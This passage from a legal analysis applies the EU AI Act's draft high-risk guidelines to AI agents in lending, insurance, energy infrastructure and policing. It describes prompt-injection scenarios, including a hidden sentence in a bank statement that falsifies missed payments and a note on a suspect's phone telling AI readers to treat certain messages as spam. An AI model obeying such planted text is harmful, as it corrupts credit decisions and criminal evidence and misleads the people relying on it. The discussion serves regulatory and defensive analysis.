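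Banks also estimate borrowers' likelihood of default to calculate how much capital they must hold. A system that does only this is outside point 5(b), but one that also scores loan applicants is high-risk (paragraphs 322 to 324). A bank can keep the capital model outside point 5(b) by running it separately, even if the scoring system uses its results (paragraph 325). The draft treats linked agents more strictly in paragraph 75 and does not explain the difference.

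### Life and health insurance

Point 5(c) refers to "risk assessment and pricing", and the European Commission considers either one enough to make a system high-risk (paragraph 313). If both were required, as an insurer might argue from the word "and", a system that rejects applicants without quoting a price would not be high-risk. The rule is stricter than in lending, where pricing alone is outside the high-risk category. For example, a health insurer's system is high-risk if it predicts a group's annual medical costs and uses them to set a premium for the group's members.

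Point 5(c) covers private long-term care insurance, personal pensions and credit life insurance, which repays a loan if the borrower dies. It does not cover motor insurance, home insurance or insurance-based investment products. A mortgage lender that sells credit life insurance could have one agent that falls under both point 5(c) and point 5(b), which covers creditworthiness assessments.

Claims handling is outside too, even when an agent checks whether a health-insurance claim is valid or determines the payment. Settling a claim applies an existing contract and need not involve a new assessment of the person's risk, although a refused claim can hurt a patient more than a higher premium would. This changes if the agent also recommends cancelling the policy or changing its terms, which paragraphs 312 and 315 include in risk assessment. An agent that decides on healthcare benefits for a public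 authority may instead fall under point 5(a), which covers essential public benefits.

Point 5(c) has no fraud exception. If an insurer adds fraud detection to its underwriting agent, the whole agent is high-risk unless the fraud feature is a distinct system (paragraph 321).

### Classifying eleven agents

The table applies the draft to agents that firms already use, are developing or could plausibly build. Customers are natural persons unless otherwise stated.

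| Agent | Verdict | Basis in the draft | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan underwriter: scores applicants for consumer loans and mortgages | High-risk | Paragraphs 296 to 302 | The bank limits it to assessing companies |
| Company-loan analyst: reads accounts and balance sheets | Not high-risk | Paragraph 74 | It also evaluates the personal finances of individual borrowers |
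| Application helper: explains the form and likely effect of answers | Not high-risk | Examples after paragraph 309 | The lender uses its estimates to screen applicants |
| Rate setter: prices loans using an outside agency's scores | Not high-risk | Paragraph 300 | It scores and prices in one process |
| Fraud investigator: checks documents and transactions | Not high-risk | Paragraphs 306 to 308 | Assessing ability to repay becomes its main task |
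| Onboarding agent: checks identity and money-laundering risk | Not high-risk | Paragraph 309 | The bank links it to credit assessment and intends it for both |
| Loan monitor: warns the bank of possible defaults | Not high-risk | Examples after paragraph 309 | Its warnings help decide who gets more credit |
| Payment agent: matches invoices and pays suppliers | Not high-risk | Paragraph 65: Annex III has no such use | It assesses customers for an overdraft |
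| Trading agent: buys and sells shares | Not high-risk | Paragraphs 65 and 304 | It assesses clients for ordinary loans; margin credit alone would not count |
| Claims agent: checks health-insurance claims and sets payments | Not high-risk | Examples after paragraph 321 | It recommends cancelling policies or changing their terms |
| Health-insurance underwriter: accepts applicants and sets premiums | High-risk | Paragraphs 311 to 313 | The insurer limits it to motor or home insurance |

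The classification depends little on the possible financial loss, as the payment and trading agents show. A forged invoice could lead a payment agent to send a company's money to a criminal, and a false news story could make a trading agent sell at a bad price. The European Financial Services Round Table (EFR), an industry group, argues in *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026) that moving from AI that answers to AI that acts can materially increase operational and cyber risks. In *AI in capital markets*, the Dutch markets supervisor (AFM) lists poisoned data and agents in high-speed markets as risks.

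Finance Magnates reports that Your Bourse has opened its trade server to AI requests, including requests to hedge or close positions, but a person must confirm these actions. The EBA's *Risk Assessment Report* (2026) notes that DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for finance, also applies to banks' AI systems.

### The loan-underwriting agent in full

Suppose a bank builds the loan agent from the earlier example for its own consumer loans and mortgages. It licenses a language model from another company and writes the agent's standing instructions and lending policy. A typical application goes through these steps:

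1. The agent reads the application form, the applicant's emails, and PDF copies of bank statements and payslips.
2. It uses a document reader to extract income, debts and missed payments, and an email tool to request anything missing.
3. It queries a credit register and sends the documents to a separate fraud-checking service.
4. It passes the figures to a conventional statistical model, which calculates a score.
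5. It writes the score and a short explanation into the bank's lending records, and stores notes for later work on the case.

The lending software uses the score to automatically approve or refuse loans of up to €5,000, while a loan officer decides on larger ones. This division is realistic, since banks told the ECB that they sometimes automate small retail loans. A conventional scoring model is also plausible, because banks are reluctant to use generative AI for scoring.

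The agent's environment includes the application form, emails, bank statements, payslips, the register's reply, the fraud check result and stored notes. It excludes the bank's instructions and lending policy, because the bank wrote them. An applicant who hides a sentence in a bank statement is therefore using one of several possible ways to manipulate the agent through its environment.

The agent is high-risk because its document reader, language model and scoring model together produce a credit score for natural persons, and both consumer loans and mortgages count as essential services. The fraud-checking service can stay outside the high-risk classification if its main purpose is fraud detection. The filter does not exempt the agent, because evaluating an applicant's economic situation from personal data is profiling.

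The bank might object that the language model only copies figures out of documents, while a simple formula calculates the score. The Act lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. Singh and colleagues also note that it was not yet clear whether logistic regression, a common statistical method for scoring, counts as AI under the Act. If it does not, paragraph 75, which refers to several AI systems, might not strictly apply.

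This objection probably fails. The assessment under paragraph 326 covers the software components, objectives and interfaces of the whole system, and the agent uses the statistical model as one of its tools. The extraction step supplies data for the score, so it cannot keep an exemption under paragraph 76. Including this step also makes practical sense because the hidden sentence enters there. If the language model follows that sentence and records no missed payments, the formula will correctly calculate a score from false figures.

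A more limited agent might only summarise the file for a loan officer. The European Commission exempts a comparable tool for public benefits, which summarises medical reports for a case handler who must review the relevant information in them before deciding. By analogy, the loan summariser could qualify for the same exemption if the officer also had to review the file and the summary made no judgement about the applicant's finances or reliability. The officer's review would have to be more than a formality. By contrast, at some banks in the ECB workshops, people only explained a credit decision when a customer asked.

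The bank is both the agent's provider and its deployer. It must therefore prove that the whole agent resists manipulation, although it did not train the model, which is the component most likely to obey a hidden instruction. It should settle its Article 25(4) agreement with the model's developer before it commits to the model. It can put some of the evidence in records it already keeps under banking law, but the ECB is not the market surveillance authority and will not assess the bank's compliance with the AI Act.

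If the bank relies on the exemption for systems already in use, it has to know which design changes are significant enough to end the exemption. For credit-scoring systems tied to capital models, paragraph 328 makes banking law's definition of a "material change" relevant. That definition concerns changes to rating models, so it may offer little guidance when a bank replaces the language model that reads the documents.

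## Agents in energy, water, transport and digital infrastructure

Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and its user must be an organisation that a Member State has identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on keeping essential services running. Many agents at a power company will not meet the first requirement, since forecasting demand or answering engineers' questions does not directly protect the infrastructure.

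In point 2 of Annex III, digital infrastructure includes cloud services, data centres and public telecoms networks, and water supply includes waste water. The electricity and gas entries leave out hydrogen and oil, and road traffic leaves out waterways. Nuclear-specific systems are outside point 2, although a safety component in the ordinary electrical part of a nuclear plant could be inside it. Point 2 does not cover trains and aircraft, but AI built into them can be high-risk under Article 6(1).

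### Six ways to protect infrastructure

Under paragraph 184 of the draft, an AI system is a safety component of critical infrastructure only if its intended use is one of these:

- detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm or damage, such as abnormal behaviour in a network
- detecting a need for maintenance or inspection where neglect could directly endanger the infrastructure and people, for example because parts are worn
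- preventing harm, for example by blocking a start-up when something looks abnormal
- controlling or limiting harm by adjusting how the infrastructure runs
- reducing the consequences of a dangerous condition, for example by triggering a safe stop
- controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function.

The first two uses involve only detection, so an agent can qualify as a safety component without controlling any equipment. The last use matters for linked agents because an agent that supervises an automatic shutdown system is a safety component even if a much simpler controller carries out the shutdown.

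Paragraph 181 excludes systems that only support, inform, organise or optimise, such as tools that manage trouble tickets in a telecoms network, predict network load or check photographs of newly installed electricity meters. Paragraph 185 also excludes components designed solely to prevent non-physical harm or damage caused by third parties. Read literally, that would exclude an agent that only spots saboteurs. But the European Commission lists cameras, radar and drone-control systems that guard the perimeter of electricity sites as high-risk, so the provider of a similar agent should treat it as high-risk too.

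A system used solely for cybersecurity is also outside point 2 (paragraph 187). Examples are an AI honeypot, which is a decoy that attracts attackers to identify them, and a system that monitors a grid's communication networks for intruders and alerts security staff, independently of the systems that control physical equipment. An agent that could also shut down a pumping station after a break-in would have a physical safety role, so its provider should not rely on this exclusion. Although security agents handle attackers' material, and some honeypots engage with attackers directly, Chapter III does not require their providers to make them resist manipulation. Other laws, such as the network security directive, NIS2, may apply to their operators.

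### When a failure would endanger people

The word "only" in paragraph 184 is hard to reconcile with the Act. The paragraph lists only safety functions, but the definition in Article 3(14) also covers components whose failure endangers people or property.

The July 2026 amendment makes the omission more serious. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds Article 6(1a), under which systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimisation, automation or user assistance are not safety components. Article 6(1b) makes an exception for any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety". Article 6(1a) applies to the whole Act, so the exception should apply to point 2 too. An agent that a grid operator uses purely to save money would then be a safety component if a wrong command could start a fire.

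One argument against this reading is that the legislators wanted a narrower category. In Recital 7 of the amending regulation, they express concern that the old definition could make too many systems high-risk. But the same legislators wrote Article 6(1b), and its wording is plain. The European Commission also accepts this reasoning for regulated products. It treats a system that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, and it would be odd to apply a laxer test to a city's gas network.

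Under paragraph 39, on regulated products, failures include missed detections, false alarms and late responses, and external influences can cause them. An agent that obeys a planted instruction has arguably malfunctioned because of an external influence. If so, when classifying the agent, the provider has to consider what would happen if it did what an attacker wanted. The danger must be more than theoretical, and purely financial loss or minor disruption is not enough.

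### How much a backup counts

Under paragraph 186, providers should consider whether a redundant or backup system directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. A backup does not settle the classification, but several of the draft's exclusions depend on one. For example, a tool that predicts when gas pipelines need maintenance is not high-risk, because the existing safety systems keep working independently.

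An agent's backup should not depend on anything that could mislead the agent. A protective relay that measures the current in a line and disconnects the line at a fixed limit works regardless of what the agent has read. A second program that takes its data from the same database as the agent could fail together with it. A control-room operator who sees only the agent's summary is also a weak backup.

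A backup also has to address the particular harm. The relay that protects a transformer from overload will not stop an agent from energising a line while a crew is working on it. A provider that relies on backups should list the dangerous things its agent could do or fail to do, and name the safeguard for each. If even one has no safeguard, that may be enough to make the agent a safety component.

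### Examples on both sides of the line

Some of the draft's examples are difficult to tell apart:

| Task | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies in grid data | To support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | To give operators anomalies to check, or to guide later improvements |
| Finding worn parts | Detecting infrastructure parts that may need replacement | Predictive maintenance for roads and gas pipelines |
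| Watching a site | Perimeter surveillance at electricity sites | Patrol robots in heating plants that can only detect problems |
| Managing traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing anything |

The traffic examples are consistent because only the first system acts, but the grid examples are inconsistent. The excluded grid system is left out because it only enriches the operator's decision, yet the high-risk system also supports an operator's decision. Under paragraph 70, moreover, human involvement is not a reason to leave a system out of Annex III. Timing could explain part of the difference, since an analysis for next year's improvements does not protect the grid today, but the excluded example also covers anomalies that an operator checks while the grid is running.

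The European Commission also excludes a system that warns a grid control centre of impending outages, partly because a false warning does not itself cause an outage. This reasoning does not account for missed warnings. In the draft's own example of a system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges, the danger is that the system might miss a potential collapse. Someone who wanted to damage a transformer would likewise try to prevent the agent from issuing a warning, perhaps by feeding it false sensor readings.

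Whether there are backups best explains the maintenance examples. Detecting worn parts would be a safety function where nothing else reliably prevents the failure, but not where it is one precaution among several. The Commission undermines this explanation by adding, for roads, that the system "can function without it". Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as not necessary for the system to function, and the bridge detector is high-risk even though the bridges can operate without it.

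The draft classes a real-time translation tool as high-risk if it helps a transport control centre communicate with drivers, even though paragraph 181 would seem to exclude it because it conveys information and does not directly protect a road or vehicle. A provider of a general translation agent might never think to check point 2.

A provider whose agent resembles both high-risk and non-high-risk examples should first consider the consequences of failure, because Article 6(1b) is binding law and the examples are part of a non-binding draft. If a missed warning or wrong action could injure someone and no independent safeguard would prevent the injury, the provider should treat the agent as high-risk.

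If an independent safeguard exists, the provider can rely on the more favourable example, but its documentation should match the facts of that example. The provider of a warning agent should state in the instructions that the agent does not control equipment and is one of several precautions, and should require the operator to keep the separate safety systems running. The provider should record its reasoning and review it when the final guidelines are published.

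The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* briefing on the draft, expects the Article 6(3) filter to be of little use for infrastructure, because directly protecting infrastructure goes beyond a narrow or preparatory task. An example in the draft supports this view, since the Commission finds that none of the filter's four conditions applies to a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

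### Whether the operator is a critical entity

Under paragraph 190, a safety component is high-risk under point 2 only if it is used by an entity that a Member State has identified as critical. McCann FitzGerald notes that the same AI system falls outside point 2 when an operator without that status uses it. Two water companies could therefore use the same agent to control pressure, but it would be high-risk only at the company identified as critical.

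This condition comes from the Commission's interpretation, not the text of point 2. Article 3(62) of the Act uses the directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which concerns the facilities and networks needed for an essential service, not the legal status of the company that runs them. In point 2, the word "critical" appears in the heading and before "digital infrastructure", but not before "water" or "electricity". The Commission's reading gives operators certainty, because they know whether a Member State has identified them. A court could still decide that a waterworks serving a whole town is critical infrastructure regardless of its owner's status.

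The provider may not know whether it is selling to a critical operator, because operators need not disclose that status. The European Commission suggests two solutions in paragraph 191. The provider can build its system to the high-risk requirements regardless of who buys it, or a critical operator can demand compliance in its tender or contract without giving the reason. Such a demand does not reveal the operator's status, since other operators may want a compliant system for security or liability reasons.

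A provider can infer little from the absence of a demand, and it has to classify its agent before release, when it may not have customers yet. A provider that markets a safety agent to grid operators in general should expect some of them to be critical and should comply from the start. It could instead consistently limit the agent to operators without critical status. A critical operator that bought the agent anyway would then risk becoming its provider.

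The draft guidelines do not cover an operator that gains critical status after buying an agent. The operator has not changed the agent's purpose, so Article 25(1)(c) does not clearly make the operator the provider, and the vendor may never learn of the new status. Contracts should settle in advance who will bring the agent into compliance and who will pay.

National authorities supervise all point 2 systems, because the amended Article 75(1) excludes them from the AI Office's exclusive competence.

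### What utilities use AI for

Recent reports from the power industry, mostly American, describe AI for forecasting and planning more than for control. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes utilities using AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) covers work by the Texas grid operator ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning new grid connections. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade articles, includes one on a forecasting partnership between Google and the utility Santee Cooper. Of these uses, only prioritizing maintenance might be high-risk under the draft.

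*AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. This funding does not show that operators already rely on such tools. These reports are also weak evidence about agents, because "AI" in the power industry often means conventional forecasting software. They are even weaker evidence about water, telecoms or traffic operations in Europe.

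Wilden also found that inconsistent results and outputs that nobody can audit limit wider use. One expert told her that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why. Such a utility would struggle to tell whether a planted document or false reading had caused an agent's mistake. Utility Dive reports that New York's audit of its utilities' use of AI found a risk in their "growing dependency" on it.

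### A grid-operations agent in three versions

A software company sells an agent to firms that run local electricity networks. The agent combines a language model with a conventional forecasting program, and reads weather reports, meter data, sensor readings, maintenance tickets and engineers' notes. The company offers three versions. The assessments below apply to customers that are critical entities.

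The first version forecasts tomorrow's load and sends the forecast to the planning team, and it is not high-risk. The European Commission excludes demand forecasting where separate systems handle the core safety functions. It even excludes 15-minute forecasts of grid imbalances that could mislead market participants and affect grid stability, because it sees no direct link to harm. An attacker who distorted the load forecast could cost the operator money, but Chapter III would not require the agent to be resistant to the attack.

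The second version warns the control room about overloaded equipment and likely outages. It closely resembles the outage-warning system that the draft excludes, so it is probably not high-risk if protective relays work independently of the agent and its warnings are one precaution among several. That classification changes if operators depend on the agent when deciding how to distribute load or whether to shut down part of the grid. The vendor can't control how much operators come to trust the warnings, but it does decide how to describe the agent. A vendor whose brochure presents the agent as the operator's main protection against equipment failure should treat this version as high-risk.

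The third version opens and closes switches itself. If its purpose includes preventing overloads, it is high-risk, because controlling the network to limit physical damage is the fourth function in paragraph 184. If the vendor describes its purpose only as cutting costs, the agent may fall outside the draft's list, but Article 6(1b) should still make it a safety component because a wrong command could endanger a crew. The vendor could argue that interlocks prevent every dangerous command, but it would need evidence for each one.

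Requiring an operator to approve each command would not make the third version exempt, as with other Annex III uses. If the first version works with the third to control the grid, then under paragraph 75, the forecasting component is part of the high-risk system, so the vendor must also consider what happens when someone distorts the forecast. A customer that bought only the forecasting version and gave it access to the switching controls could become the provider under Article 25(1)(c).

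On the Commission's reading, none of the three versions is high-risk under point 2 at an operator without critical status, even the one that switches loads. The vendor may not know which customers have that status, so the practical course is to build the third version to the high-risk standard for everyone. The vendor can sell the first version as an ordinary product, and should decide how to treat the second after examining the safeguards at the sites where it will run.

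### AI built into regulated equipment

Infrastructure operators also buy equipment that EU product law regulates, and AI inside that equipment can be high-risk under Article 6(1), whether or not the customer is a critical entity. An AI system that predicts a dangerous rise in pressure and shuts down a pressure vessel could therefore be high-risk at a small heating company that point 2 does not cover.

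The European Commission's examples of safety components include a system that monitors gas concentrations in a potentially explosive atmosphere and commands a shutdown, and one that monitors a train's speed to prevent collisions and derailments. A safety component can be a software update, an add-on or a remote service (paragraph 22), so an agent that a vendor connects to existing equipment over the internet can still qualify.

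Recital 55 limits the cybersecurity exclusion to critical infrastructure. Under paragraph 38, a cybersecurity component of a regulated product can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. The provider of a security agent for both power grids and industrial pressure equipment may therefore need to classify it separately for each use.

The Act's requirements will apply to pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, though the Commission may limit any that duplicate product rules. Railway equipment and aircraft, like machinery, are in Section B of Annex I and will follow their sectoral laws. If a system falls under both Annex III and a product law in Section A, the amended Article 43(3) requires the provider to follow the product law's assessment procedure.

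## Agents in policing and prosecution

Point 6 of Annex III lists five high-risk uses of AI in law enforcement: assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, detecting lies, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing the risk that someone will offend, and profiling people in criminal investigations. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an agent that only searches, translates and organises case files does none of these, so it is not high-risk. Yet much of what it reads comes from suspects' phones and computers, and a suspect has reason to plant text there to manipulate the agent.

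### Who counts as law enforcement

The Act treats a body as a law enforcement authority if the law gives it the task of preventing, investigating, detecting or prosecuting crimes, or of carrying out criminal penalties. This includes prosecutors, probation services and prisons as well as the police. Criminal courts count too, although point 8 of Annex III, on the administration of justice, also covers them. Point 6 covers EU bodies that support national authorities as well, such as the European Public Prosecutor's Office and Europol, the EU's police cooperation agency.

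Some authorities do both criminal and administrative work, and only the criminal work comes under point 6. A customs service's agent can be high-risk if it helps to investigate smugglers, but not if it only checks import declarations. The same distinction applies to tax offices and to financial intelligence units, which analyse reports of suspicious transactions. An offence that national law calls administrative may still be criminal under EU law, where "criminal offence" has its own meaning. The nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty both count (paragraph 350).

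The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security. But if a vendor intends an agent for both an intelligence service and the police, the police use can make it high-risk (paragraph 345). The intelligence service would still have no duties as a deployer.

A private firm acts "on behalf of" an authority when the authority delegates work to it or asks for its help in a specific case. A laboratory that authenticates recordings for a prosecutor would qualify, but a bank that screens payments to meet its own anti-money-laundering duties does not. That could change if detectives asked the bank to work out which associates of a named customer were probably involved, and the vendor of the bank's AI agent had intended it for such requests.

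### The five uses

Point 6(a) covers systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. The draft's examples include tools that use police reports, statements and restraining orders to rate the danger to a victim of domestic violence, and tools that score how likely someone is to be trafficked. Both profile people, so the Article 6(3) filter does not apply. Point 6(a) does not cover tools that forecast accidents, crowd crushes or crime in an area. The European Commission notes that underestimating the risk can lead police to withhold protection. An abuser whose messages are in the file therefore has a motive to manipulate the agent that reads them.

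Point 6(b) covers polygraphs and similar tools, including those that infer deception from facial expressions, eye movements or stress in the voice. An agent that transcribes interviews may flag that a suspect started speaking faster or at a higher pitch, as long as it draws no conclusion about truthfulness. A language model could easily draw such a conclusion by adding that the suspect "seemed evasive".

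Point 6(c) covers evaluating the reliability of evidence in an open investigation or prosecution. This includes checking whether a recording is authentic, whether someone has altered a document, whether an informant is credible, and whether a piece of evidence fits the other available information. It does not cover restoring a blurred image, reconstructing a crime scene, or matching a bullet's markings against a database.

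One of the exclusions is hard to reconcile with this list. A tool that sorts child sexual abuse images into new material, known material and deepfakes is outside point 6(c), on the grounds that it only helps police to prioritise. But recognising a deepfake involves judging whether an image is authentic. If the label will also serve as evidence against a suspect, the provider should treat the tool as high-risk.

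Point 6(d) covers assessing the risk that a person will offend or reoffend. Examples are a score for young suspects in detention and a tool that informs parole decisions. A system that collects and pre-sorts convictions and probation reports for an officer falls within this use, but the filter can exempt it because the task is preparatory.

Point 6(e) covers profiling during the detection, investigation or prosecution of crime. It includes systems that single out possible suspects from witness descriptions or flag social media users as potential extremists. It does not include a system that compares crime reports and suggests that one offender committed several burglaries. Although such a system uses descriptions of suspects, its output concerns incidents and not a particular person. Systems that detect suspicious payment patterns are also not covered, unless they use personal data to assess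 the people behind the payments.

### The ban on predicting crime from profiles alone

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban already applies, and neither the filter nor the postponement of the high-risk rules affects it. A system is lawful under this article, and high-risk under point 6(d), if it supports a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity (paragraph 368). In the parole example, those facts come from the conviction.

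The line between high-risk and banned systems is less clear before the police have a suspect. In one of the draft's examples, a child is missing and a system suggests suspects by examining the movements and past offences of registered sex offenders in the neighbourhood. The European Commission considers this high-risk profiling, not a banned practice, because past crimes and other verifiable facts support the result. But an old conviction does not connect anyone to this disappearance, and elsewhere the draft refers to a reasonable suspicion that already exists about the person. A possible answer is that the ban is mainly about predicting new crimes, while this system is used to find whoever committed a crime that may already have happened.

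That answer does not help with the system that flags potential extremists. If that system used only posts and contacts to predict who would commit an attack, it would closely resemble a banned system, but the draft's example covers only the separate ban on social scoring.

Paragraph 367 also appears to leave a gap. It excludes systems based solely on past criminal behaviour from point 6(d), as if they were banned, but the ban in Article 5(1)(d) does not mention past criminal behaviour. Point 6(d) lists assessing past criminal behaviour as a separate use, so a provider should treat such a system as high-risk if the ban does not apply.

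NL Times' *RTI-G*, a page of news headlines, reports that by August 2023 the Dutch police had stopped using an algorithm that predicted who would become violent, and that they discontinued another tool, CAS, in February 2026. CAS forecast where crimes were likely rather than who would commit them, so it would probably have been outside point 6.

### When biometrics also matter

Point 1 of Annex III covers biometric systems, including remote identification and emotion recognition, and can apply to a police agent that point 6 does not cover. A tool that predicts dangerous crowding at a concert from the density of people is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if it also recognises anger in their faces or voices. The interview agent that flags a change of tone also needs to be checked for emotion recognition. Automated number plate readers are outside both points because they identify vehicles.

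### A case-file agent, step by step

Suppose a software firm sells an agent to a police fraud unit. Detectives have seized phones and laptops from a group suspected of selling fake investments, and the devices hold 200,000 messages, documents and recordings in four languages. The agent does the following:

1. It transcribes the recordings and translates everything into the detectives' language.
2. It removes duplicates and groups the remaining items by subject.
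3. When a detective asks a question, it plans a search, reads the results and searches again until it has an answer.
4. It builds a timeline of calls, meetings and payments, with a link to the source of each entry.
5. It drafts a summary of the file for the prosecutor.

In paragraph 365, the European Commission lists transcription, translation, clustering, duplicate detection, search and timeline reconstruction among the tasks outside point 6(c). It does not mention summaries, but a summary that makes no judgement about the evidence or the people in it should also fall outside. An agent's ability to plan its own searches does not change how these tasks are classified.

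These tasks can fall within point 6 of Annex III. An agent that arranges a suspect's phone locations in a timeline is only repeating the records. If it infers from them that he is probably the group's courier, it is evaluating his behaviour, and point 6(e) applies.

When the police are already testing financial documents for their reliability as evidence, the draft treats an agent that indexes and tags the documents for that test as within point 6(c) but exempt through the filter. The work is almost the same as the indexing in paragraph 365, but here the provider has to document its assessment and register the system. A vendor that cannot tell how detectives will use its index would be wise to do both.

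Suppose one of the suspects has used a note on his phone to tell any AI system that reads it to treat messages from a certain account as spam. If the agent obeys, its searches miss those messages, so the timeline and the prosecutor's summary omit them too. Chapter III does not require the vendor to make the agent resist the note. A detective could discover the problem by reading the original messages, but the unit bought the agent because nobody has time to read 200,000 items. The missing messages might also have helped another suspect prove his innocence.

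The vendor might add one of these features:

| Added feature | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests that cases elsewhere involve the same fraud | Not high-risk | It links incidents without profiling anyone |
| Shows every statement about one meeting side by side | Not high-risk | The detective makes the comparison |
| Marks a statement as unreliable because phone records contradict it | High-risk | Point 6(c) includes consistency with other information |
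| Checks whether a recording is a deepfake | High-risk | Point 6(c) includes authenticity |
| Ranks the people in the file by likely involvement | High-risk | This is profiling under point 6(e) |
| Estimates which witnesses are in danger of reprisals | High-risk | Point 6(a) covers potential victims |
| Compares faces in seized videos with a police database | High-risk | Point 1(a) covers remote biometric identification |
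| Predicts who will commit fraud from personality traits alone | Banned | Article 5(1)(d) |

A single high-risk feature can make the whole agent high-risk. If the deepfake check feeds the timeline and summary, the linked parts count as one system under paragraph 75, and the vendor must also make the translation and search steps resist the planted note. The vendor could instead sell the deepfake checker separately and have detectives upload recordings by hand. That should keep the search agent outside point 6, as long as it neither chooses the recordings nor uses the results.

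Detectives can also add a feature by asking for it. If a detective types "Which of these witnesses is lying?", a language model will probably answer. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that a senior Derbyshire officer faces a misconduct investigation over claims of letting a general-purpose assistant make decisions in criminal cases. The Act does not apply to British policing, but the same could happen in any force. The vendor should exclude questions like the one about witnesses in its instructions and make the agent refuse them. Otherwise, a force that routinely asks them could turn the product into a high-risk system and become its provider.

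### What police forces and Europol have tried

There is little public evidence of European police forces using agents that plan and act on their own. The tools that forces have disclosed mostly search, sort or transcribe material, and an officer decides what to do next.

The Dutch police introduced a chatbot called PolitieGPT in May 2026. According to *Police GPT* (2026), an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, officers use it to ask about internal policies and to summarise, translate or rewrite documents. It runs an open-source model on the police's own infrastructure, cannot retrieve anything from the internet and is not meant for data from criminal cases. These limits give an attacker few ways to manipulate the chatbot, although an officer can still upload a document that an outsider wrote.

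Dutch investigators search evidence with a platform called Hansken. AI Justice Atlas' *Netherlands* (2026), from the University of Oxford, reports that it saves dozens or even hundreds of hours in investigations with several terabytes of data. The same page describes a police model called Threat to Life, which looks for signs of life-threatening acts. Point 6 would probably cover that model if it assesses particular people, but it would not cover Hansken's searches.

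The closest published example of a case-file agent comes from journalism rather than policing. *How We Deployed AI Agents* (Vrancken, 2026) describes agents that the company ML6 built with journalists to explore the archive on the murder of the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme, which runs to more than 250 metres of police material. The example shows that such agents can be built for a real investigation file, though the account is the developer's own.

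Britain has published more about its tools. Notes de Seguretat's *AI in policing*, a post on a Catalan government blog, summarises a study that found 70 AI tools in the criminal justice system of England and Wales, including 27 in operation and 34 in pilots. Private companies had developed more than half of them. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reports that tools under development with the software company Palantir will let investigators use AI to analyse data from mobile phones. Evidence of the benefits is still at an early stage, and one aim of the College of Policing's *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools* is to work out how to measure costs and outcomes consistently.

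In its programme for 2026 to 2028, Europol (2025) plans to expand ODIN, a test environment where it can develop and train models on operational data. The programme's executive summary does not mention agents. Computer Weekly reports that in 2021 inspectors from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, found almost no documentation from the period when Europol was developing its first models. Europol had also not considered the risks of bias or statistical inaccuracy. According to Solomon, an investigative outlet, Europol never used those models in operations.

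Two newer Europol plans would matter more for manipulation. The EDPS's *Executive summary of a Prior Consultation Opinion on Europol's environment* (2026) concerns an environment for retrieving and processing online data, where any agent would read pages that suspects can edit. The European Commission (2026) proposed a new Europol regulation in June 2026, citing criminals' use of encrypted communications and automation. *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight*, from the digital rights network EDRi, objects to the proposal's automatic uploads of national police data and its shared environment for analysis. In a shared environment, text planted in one country's evidence could also mislead an agent working on another country's case.

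### Registration, supervision and secrecy

Providers of high-risk police systems have largely the same technical duties as other providers, but the public can see much less of how they meet those duties. Article 49(4) requires them to register their systems in a secure, non-public section of the EU database, which only the Commission and the supervising authorities can access. The entries omit the description of the system's inputs and operating logic. Police systems exempted from high-risk classification are registered in the same section.

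The supervisor is also different, because Article 74(8) requires each Member State to choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. The EDPS supervises Europol and other EU bodies. Its *Use of AI in the field of criminal justice and law enforcement* presents a 2025 concept paper that sets priorities for this work. These authorities know the law on personal data well, but they may need to hire people who can judge whether an agent resists a planted instruction. They have some time, since police systems released before December 2027 may have until August 2030 to comply.

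When a biometric system for police use needs an outside conformity assessment, Article 43(1) requires the supervising authority to carry it out instead of a commercial body. If there is an urgent threat to public security or to someone's life, Article 46(2) also lets police put a high-risk system into service before an authority has approved an exception to the normal assessment. They must request approval during or immediately after use, and if the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results.

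If a police force develops its own system, the technical documentation stays on its premises, and only supervisory staff with the right security clearance may see it (Article 78(3)). A force that buys a system must monitor it and report back to the provider, but Articles 26(5) and 72(2) exempt sensitive operational data, meaning data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The planted note in the fraud case could well qualify. The police would have good reason to keep it secret, but the provider would then lack the example it needs to repair the agent, and the same manipulation could work on other forces' agents. A contract could reduce this problem by requiring the force to send the provider a reconstructed version without case details.

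### The case for and against leaving evidence search out

The European Commission gives two reasons for leaving evidence search out of point 6. First, point 6(c) refers only to evaluating the reliability of evidence, which is narrower than working with evidence. Second, the uses in point 6 mainly concern systems that act directly on people or can materially influence decisions (paragraph 371).

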